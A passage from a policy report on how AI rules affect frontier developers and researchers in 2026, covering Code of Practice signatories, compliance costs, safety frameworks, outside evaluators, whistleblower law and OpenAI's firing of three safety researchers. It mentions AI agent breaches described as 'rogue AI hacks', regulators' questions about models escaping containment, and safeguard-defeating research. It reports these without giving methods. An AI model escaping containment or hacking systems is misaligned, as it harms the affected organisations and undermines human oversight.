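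Britain reacted similarly. Lord Tarassenko proposed giving AISI statutory powers partly because of the Hugging Face breach, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and Miller wrote that the breach is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the cyber bill. Yet after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers still put an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

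California's SB 53 passed months before Mythos and the agent breaches, and no comparable incident prompted it. If any important product launch counts as an alarming event, the explanation becomes almost impossible to disprove, because some launch will have come before every law. This is the problem with calling ChatGPT's release the event behind SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

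### What so few cases can show

These comparisons cannot prove what caused any government's choice, because there are about as many explanations as governments and several often predict the same choice. Britain, for example, had existing regulators, a dependence on American models and a respected testing institute, each of which could have discouraged a statute.

The cases are also not independent. New York copied much of California's law, South Korea borrowed from the EU, and every government was reacting to the same few companies. If an explanation fits California, counting New York as a second success would overstate the support for it.

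Most comparisons of AI policy use well-known governments, which may not be representative. Wiener's team tried to avoid the same weakness by drawing risks at random. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compared eight jurisdictions and acknowledged that they were not representative. Adding more countries would help only to a limited extent, because few host a frontier developer or buy enough AI to influence one. Researchers could instead draw a random sample of AI risks, from hiring bias to weapons, and compare how each government treats them.

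Changes within one country provide somewhat better evidence, because much else stays the same. Between April and June 2026 the United States kept its president, its Constitution and its leading developers, so Mythos is a good candidate for the cause of the new policy. British ministers delayed their bill just after American policy changed in early 2025. Neither comparison isolates a single cause, because rivalry with China also influenced American policy, and British ministers were arguing about copyright at the same time.

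Future decisions could test the explanations better than past ones, because nobody can fit a prediction to a result that isn't known yet. Dependence will look less important if Britain passes a frontier AI law while the US government still objects to foreign regulation. Visible incidents will look less important if Congress passes such a law without another shock like Mythos.

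## Effects on AI companies

The new rules have had a clearer effect on what frontier developers publish about safety than on how much risk they accept. Most large Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice. The high cost estimates that critics often quote against the AI Act concern its high-risk rules, which apply to far more companies than the frontier duties do. In the best-known cases of AI products arriving late in Europe, the stated cause was privacy law, competition law or American export controls.

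### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's list looked like this in September 2026:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters: large American companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow |
| Signed all three chapters: others | Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
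| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |

There are now 21 full signatories, compared with the 26 that Euronews (2025) reported when the European Commission first published the names. Some small firms, such as Accexible, are no longer listed, but every large company that Euronews named still is. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not signed either.

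Meta said that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It also complained of legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land. Meta must still comply with the Act despite its objections to the Code.

xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and rejected the two lighter ones, whose transparency and copyright rules it considered harmful, as Outlook Business reported. The choice makes more sense if the company worried less about safety testing than about disclosing or defending its training data, though that is an inference.

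Meta and xAI later signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord has no penalties, whereas the Code is a way to meet duties that the Commission can enforce with fines. The two companies' objections in Europe therefore seem to concern particular terms and legal exposure more than making safety commitments in general.

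Companies had a practical reason to sign the Code. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that those that declined would miss out on the legal certainty it offers. Anthropic praised the Code as an example of flexible standards. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Many of the Code's measures were also familiar to companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, a report by researchers at Oxford, compares the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. It quotes passages describing what companies already did or had promised to do in the areas the draft covered. For a developer with an established testing programme, signing meant less new work than the length of the Code suggests.

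### What compliance costs

The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before legislators added the rules for general-purpose models. The assessment's estimates therefore cover high-risk uses such as hiring software, but not the current duties of frontier developers.

A study for the Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated compliance costs for a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to run it. A small firm with a single product could therefore spend more on the management system than on developing the product, while a medical device manufacturer that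 already has such a system would pay much less.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, gave a far higher estimate, that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at CEPS objected that the estimate applied the cost of high-risk rules to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Applied only to that share, the same method would give roughly €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. The researchers added that the cost rate used was a maximum, for companies that were not already taking any of the required precautions.

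Both sides were forecasting, because the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and nobody has yet measured what they cost. The Commission has said that its digital simplification package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that total covers changes to privacy, data and cybersecurity rules as well as the AI delay.

Suppose the company with $2 billion in revenue that is preparing its model for release in June 2027 employs 50 people solely to meet the frontier duties in the EU and state rules, at $400,000 each. They would cost $20 million a year, or 1% of revenue. The staffing figure is an assumption, and the company would probably employ some of these people anyway. By comparison, its training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take about 67 million hours on H100 chips at half their peak speed, and would cost roughly $135 million at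 $2 an hour. A delay could cost the company more than the salaries if a competitor released a similar model first.

### Products that reached Europe late

The figures that Smith cited for delayed or withheld model releases, 11% in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom, do not reveal the causes. Individual cases give a better idea:

| Product | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Meta postponed its European launch in June 2024; it reached Britain in October 2024 and the EU in March 2025 | Privacy regulators' concerns about training on users' posts |
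| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold it back from the EU; it reached iPhones there in spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic disabled both worldwide on 12 June 2026 | American export controls |

Meta planned to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, but the Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, and its British counterpart asked it to wait. Meta said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant. Britain had kept the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), almost unchanged after Brexit, yet Meta AI launched there five months earlier than in the EU. The way regulators and Meta handled the dispute must therefore have mattered as well as the text of the law.

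Apple argued that the Digital Markets Act could force it to open its devices to competitors in ways that weakened users' privacy and security. It was also in a wider conflict with the Commission over that law and had an interest in showing Europeans what they might lose under the law. Apple's stated concerns may have been both valid and a bargaining tool.

Neither company blamed the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. But they could have been anticipating those duties, and developers often give no reason when they skip a market. The AI Act may account for some of the 11%, but the public evidence does not show how much.

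The third case is the clearest because the US government gave Anthropic a direct order (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available (The Next Web, 2026), but European officials had to negotiate with the White House to regain access to the others. The order also created a compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

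### Safety frameworks before and after the rules

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The new laws were not the only cause, because the deadline that companies accepted at the Seoul summit fell five months before the Code was final and seven months before California's governor signed SB 53.

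The rules had a more distinctive effect on which subjects the frameworks cover. The Code covers harmful manipulation, for example, while SB 53 does not. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the Code. The four risks listed there, including harmful manipulation, match the Code's list. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, after Google had signed the Code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several developers had added sections on manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves.

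Wider coverage did not always bring firmer commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider". The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%.

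Two companies changed their frameworks while the researchers were working:

- xAI's February 2025 draft promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some emergencies. The August version said only that the company "may" do such things.
- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly as AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. Its September 2025 version referred instead to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models when deciding on release.

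xAI published its weaker version 20 days after announcing that it would sign the Code's safety chapter. This is awkward for anyone who expects signing to make a company's public promises stricter. Lawyers may have preferred vaguer wording once regulators could hold companies to it, but SB 53 was still a bill at the time, and neither company gave that explanation. The changes may also concern only the published text. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can improve its internal procedures while simplifying its public documents.

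Anthropic and OpenAI now separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remained a voluntary statement of what the company considered best practice. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew.

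Two months later the company removed from its voluntary policy the promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It explained the decision publicly and at length. SB 53 did not prevent the change because it contains no duty to pause. Keeping two documents also lets a company put its most ambitious promises in the one that regulators are less likely to enforce.

Anthropic was not alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies twice a year. Their grades for safety frameworks can be compared with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025):

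| Company | Position on the Code | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, through Google | C+ | C |
| Meta | Refused | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D+ | D |
| Mistral | Signed | Not graded | F |

Signing the Code does not predict improvement in this small group. The experts raised the grade of Meta, the one company that refused to sign, and lowered the grades of two companies that signed at least the safety chapter. California law also requires Meta to publish a framework, and that requirement may have influenced the new version. The grades are averages of a few people's judgments, and the evidence ends on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could impose fines.

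Mistral received an F because it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. The Code lets signatories keep the full text of their frameworks private, so Mistral may have one that the graders could not see.

The same secrecy prevents a proper comparison of model reports, so outsiders have to rely on system cards, the public documents that describe a model and its tests. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one, despite promising to share its results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found fuller testing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026, but almost no independent review of the companies' own evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

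Enforcement may eventually produce better evidence. According to Uuk, the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after the agent breaches of 2026. Their answers are confidential, but they would let officials compare the companies' practices before and after the breaches, which studies of published frameworks cannot do.

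### One standard for the whole world?

The Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, should be strong for some duties on frontier AI developers. A developer trains a model once and keeps its weights under one security system, so it would gain little by testing only the European version for its ability to help people develop biological weapons.

OpenAI's joint document for California and the EU fits this expectation. A later edition of METR's template, from November 2025, is also meant to satisfy both sets of rules in a single framework, and it marks which law each passage comes from. Some of the subject matter, such as manipulation, comes from the EU's rules, while the duty to publish comes from California's, so it is hard to say how much of any company's worldwide practice is due to the Brussels effect and how much to California's law.

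Companies can still treat Europe separately when they distribute a model. Meta's licences for the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU. Anthropic's California compliance framework, as the company describes it, covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control but does not mention manipulation, which Anthropic must analyse for the AI Office because it signed the Code.

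The laws may also diverge. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared US state bills with the EU's rules and found that they agree on the broad outline but differ on definitions and scope. If those differences grow, companies will find it harder to write one document that satisfies every regulator.

Privacy law is a mixed precedent. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the law would not cover them.

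### What the GDPR did to companies

The GDPR is the best available guide to how a large EU technology law affects business, because economists have had years to measure its effects. Their studies mostly compare affected companies with similar ones elsewhere.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young European technology companies with American ones. In the first months after GDPR took effect, European companies had 17.6% fewer investment deals a week than expected from the American trend, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. The period was short, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

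GDPR also had a large effect on new products. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. Because the store serves the whole world, the researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison and had to rely heavily on timing.

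*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) used records from a cloud computing company to compare European and American firms. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The paper estimated that the law had made data about 20% more expensive to use. Some of the reduction in stored data was intended, since the law bars companies from keeping personal data they do not need.

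The GDPR hurt small companies most. In *The GDPR Effect*, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to Europeans. Exposure to the law reduced profits by about 8% and sales by 2%. Large technology companies were hardly affected, while small ones lost almost twice the average share of profit. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018.

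None of these studies measures the value of the privacy that people gained, so they cannot show whether the law was worthwhile. They are also a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk rules than to its frontier duties. The GDPR applies to almost every business with European customers, including many that cannot afford a lawyer. The strictest AI duties apply to a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on computing. The thresholds exempt most start-ups, and a fixed cost that drives a small app from the market is a minor expense for a company the size of Google.

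The GDPR still affects which AI products Europeans can use, as the delays to Meta AI suggest. The EU rules that developers face therefore include much more than the AI Act, and repealing the Act's frontier duties would not change the GDPR's effects.

### European developers, investment and location

Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the whole Code in the same month that it joined other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the main parts of the Act. The two positions are consistent if Mistral saw the Code as manageable but feared the high-risk rules, which could deter the European businesses that buy its models. The German developers Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs have also signed the Code.

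Smaller companies were worried before the Act was final. In 2022, the German initiative appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 European AI start-ups. Half expected the law to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI or moving outside the EU. At least a third thought their products would be high-risk, while the Commission had estimated 5% to 15%. The respondents may not have been typical, and those considering a move may not have gone through with it. But the gap between the two estimates shows how unclear the rules were to the companies that would have to follow them. Legal uncertainty can discourage investment even if the final duties turn out to be light.

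American developers make milder versions of the same complaint. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission gained its power to fine, endorsed the Code but asked for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" regulation.

Investment figures do not show that the frontier rules drove money away. In September 2025, a month after the duties began, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. One deal is weak evidence, and Mistral might have raised more without the Act. Comparing countries is more useful. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Britain had no AI statute and still received only about 4% of the American total, so the AI Act cannot be the main reason Europe as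 a whole lags behind. The size of American capital markets and the location of the largest technology companies are more likely causes.

A frontier developer would also gain little by moving. A company that left Paris for San Francisco would have the same duties under the AI Act as long as it kept its European customers, and might take on additional duties under California law. It could escape the European duties only by giving up the European market, which none of the leading American developers has so far done entirely. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, after signing the Code, but offices near customers are weak evidence of where companies will train their models, which depends heavily on electricity, chips and capital.

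## Effects on researchers

Governments and AI companies need more people who can test frontier models, but the law gives those people few rights. Developers usually choose which outsiders can examine an unreleased model, and often pay them. Academics have no legal right of access to closed models. Safety staff at the companies have some protection when they warn the authorities, but much less when they share information with an outside evaluator.

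### Government scientists

Britain pays AISI's specialists more than it pays most civil servants. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Leading American developers were offering researchers more than $300,000, plus shares, so a scientist who chose the institute over one of them usually gave up a lot of money. But AISI's staff can test unreleased models from several rival companies, which few other jobs allow.

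The AI Office pays less. It advertised its first technical posts in 2024 as temporary contracts, with basic pay starting at roughly €50,000 a year. However, EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, and many get an allowance for living abroad. The Office has slightly more staff than AISI, but fewer than a third of its staff worked in its evaluation unit when enforcement began.

AISI also pays for research at other institutions. It launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the contributors, so some academics who study the industry's models depend partly on the industry's support.

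Other researchers can use much of what the AI Security Institute (AISI) produces. It gives away Inspect, its software for running model tests, and its website advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best. The EU has published less of its own testing, but the AI Office was one of three bodies that ran cybersecurity tests of AI agents in an international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

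The AI Office can also consult its scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who serve two-year terms. The European Commission (2025) reserved at least one place in its call for candidates for each EU country and for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if a suitable candidate applied. That could fill 30 seats, half the panel. Zenner (2025) explained in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that 48 members must come from the EU or its close trading partners, which leaves 12 seats for everyone else, including British and American experts. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a specialist in frontier AI and wanted the Commission to recruit people who had tested such models themselves.

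The independence rules make such people harder to find. A panel member cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. If the Commission applied this rule strictly, it could exclude evaluators who take no money from developers but have signed agreements to see their unreleased models.

The AI Act's scientific panel has already contributed to enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping containment. At their 23 November meeting, they were still deciding the scope of their first work on weapons, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control.

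### Demand for outside evaluators

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the EU recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. This fairly describes the AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate their models but not to involve outsiders. Signatories to the Code of Practice, however, must use independent evaluators unless one of the Code's two exceptions applies.

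The think tank interface had argued that developers should be exempt from using external evaluators only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final Code adopted a search of the same length, but it also exempts models no riskier than an existing one. Because developers classify their own models, this second exception makes it harder for evaluators to predict demand for their work.

For a rough estimate of the work involved, suppose seven developers each release three models a year that need outside testing, and a separate team spends 20 working days evaluating each model for each of the Code's four mandatory risks. The 84 evaluations would take 1,680 working days, which about seven teams could cover in a year if the work were spread evenly. But Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, which would have required 12 teams at once under the same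 assumptions.

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work. METR, one of the best known, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite raising money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Evaluators also get too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its work, but then got only four days. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. Other testers may have had longer, so OpenAI did not necessarily break the Code, but four days is a poor basis for concluding that a model cannot help someone make a pathogen. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice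 before a release.

### Who chooses and pays the testers

A developer can usually replace an evaluator whose terms it doesn't like, while an evaluator that loses access has nothing to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be.

The AI Office has started to define who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate general-purpose AI models. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a summary of the workshop published in October, describes a system for scoring evaluators. They should have expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or hacking, skill in testing models, and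 freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants were mostly positive but asked for clearer criteria on finance and management. The Office says its views may change as the field develops.

The scores should help developers that want a credible evaluator and make it harder for any developer to present a friendly consultancy as independent. They do not determine who pays the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* compares this problem to the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

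Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a similar concern. Accenture's staff will be "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access much like an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to other companies. A harsh report could put that business at risk, though there is no evidence that these financial ties have influenced a finding.

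On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. They wrote that developers should not own or govern evaluators, give them other significant business, or tie their pay to their findings. Accenture would probably fail the condition on other business. But the researchers did not rule out developers paying their evaluators, so even an evaluator that met all the conditions could worry about whether its contract would be renewed.

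Researchers who refuse payment from AI companies can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that they give it free use of their products and that it needs their permission to study unreleased models. It also shares a building with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Because the field is so small, requiring disclosure and barring researchers from working on a friend's or former employer's model would be more practical than banning all personal ties.

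Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. That would help, but developers could still avoid the strictest evaluators if they were free to choose. A regulator could go further by charging developers a fee and assigning evaluators from an approved list. The AI Office could use its scores to draw up such a list, although it has not proposed doing so.

The Office is also considering rules for embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks what evaluators should be able to see and publish, when a developer could delay or redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. Of these issues, publication rights matter most to the public, because an evaluator that can report only to the developer cannot correct the developer's public statements.

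Governor Newsom of California signed two laws regulating AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI developer's compliance with state law will have to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. A voluntary second tier will give some organisations a state credential. Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

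Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, though an audit may reduce the developer's liability for harm. The registration rules cover audits of a company's controls and processes, so a laboratory that only tests whether a model can hack may not have to register.

### Universities that modify or publish models

The AI Act's research exemption frees a university team from a provider's duties if it trains or modifies a model only for its own research. Publishing the model can create those duties, but only if the release is part of a commercial activity. A single release with a scientific paper might therefore fall outside the law, while a university that licensed the model to a spin-off company would have a weaker case for exemption.

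If the Act applies, a team that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the team does not know that amount and cannot estimate it, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

A laboratory with 64 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would need about six years to reach a third of the compute used to train a model with 1.8 × 10^25 operations. It would need only 12 days to reach the same fraction for a small model trained with 10^23 operations. The rule is therefore more likely to affect academics who heavily retrain small models than those who adapt the most powerful ones.

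A research team that modifies an AI model beyond the EU limit takes on a provider's basic duties, but only for its own changes, and the usual exemptions apply to models released under fully open licences. If the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, however, the team must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties, which few university departments could afford to meet.

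Universities can also train large models from scratch. In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, well above the Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model but below the threshold for systemic risk. Its developers published the weights, the code and their methods for preparing the data, and said they had taken the AI Act's transparency duties into account.

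### Access and protection for outside researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms to study risks such as disinformation. The AI Act gives them no similar right to examine a closed model. Academics can study open-weight models, pay for ordinary access to closed ones or apply to a developer's own programme. Under the Code, developers promise free access after release only to suitable independent evaluators, and each developer sets its own criteria for choosing them.

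Researchers who use ordinary access to test a model's safeguards have to try to defeat them, which many developers' terms of use forbid. A company could close a researcher's account mid-study or threaten to sue. At a workshop described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the speaker Elazari said that such testing was very urgent but that the people doing it had too little protection. She favoured safe harbours, which are promises or laws that shield researchers who follow agreed rules.

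The Code of Practice contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. The promise does not cover a student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account. It also does not bind prosecutors, though the US Justice Department's policy since 2022 has been not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Tests for manipulation or bias might not count as security research under that policy.

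The main objection to wider protection is that malicious users could pretend to be researchers, or that real researchers could publish working instructions for defeating a safeguard. Conditions like those in the Code would reduce much of this risk. A law could also require researchers to tell the developer first and give it time to fix the flaw. Without such protection, criminals would carry on, and the people most likely to stop testing would be researchers who can consult a university lawyer.

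### Whistleblower laws

Employees can know about dangers that no outside test would find, such as a deadline that made a team skip an evaluation. The laws that protect them differ in whom they cover and what those people can report:

| | European Union | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | SB 53 and the state's Labor Code | Employment Rights Act 1996 |
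| Who has protection | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives at risk of retaliation | Employees only | Employees and many other workers |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Any breach of law; safety staff can also report catastrophic risks | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, cover-ups |
| Where they can report outside the company | National and EU authorities; the public in some cases | Government agencies; for catastrophic risks, the state Attorney General or a federal authority | Listed regulators; others on stricter conditions |

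SB 53's main advance is letting safety staff report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The law calls these staff "covered employees" and defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform the board every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

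California's SB 53 leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. To be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law, a covered employee must reasonably believe that it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with a high threshold. By contrast, New York's existing whistleblower law can protect a warning about serious harm to a single person. SB 53 also excludes contractors and outside evaluators, whom developers often hire for safety testing. California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, but an employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who the law protects.

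The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people than British law does, but it applies only to reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not protect an employee who fears a danger that the AI Act does not regulate. It is unclear whether the Act covers internal testing, so employees who report dangers during such testing may also be unprotected, though the directive protects those who had reasonable grounds to believe that their report was covered. British law protects employees who report a danger to health or safety even if no law has been broken, and courts can award unlimited compensation. But no British regulator oversees the training of frontier models, so an employee has no obvious official to warn.

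### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", and they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News.

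OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also endorsed the recommendations in the researchers' public letter, including embedded evaluators, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

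The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another in the reasons they say they heard. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports all three:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
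- Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI said he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Wang wrote that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees it finds inconvenient.

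The dispute affects other staff regardless of who is right. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Evaluators need frank conversations with employees to learn what to test, so this fear could make outside evaluation worse even if OpenAI signs every contract it has promised.

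California's SB 53 would probably not protect what the three told METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. They would have a better case if, before their dismissal, they had warned a manager or an authority about a breach of law or a catastrophic risk. Their work suggests they were covered employees, and OpenAI was large enough for the law to apply. If they could show that such a warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. The public letter cannot support such a claim, because they wrote it after they were dismissed.

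California's SB 53 might do little to protect researchers who complain about the Hugging Face breach. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the breach. An employee who complained that OpenAI had failed to report it to California could still be protected, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the law required a report.

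The EU's directive would also be hard to use because it mainly protects reports to the employer or an authority, and an American employee would have trouble enforcing it against an American company. By signing the Code, OpenAI committed to maintaining a healthy risk culture, which includes not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks. The AI Office could ask how the dismissals fit with that commitment, but it covers reports to authorities, and METR is not one.

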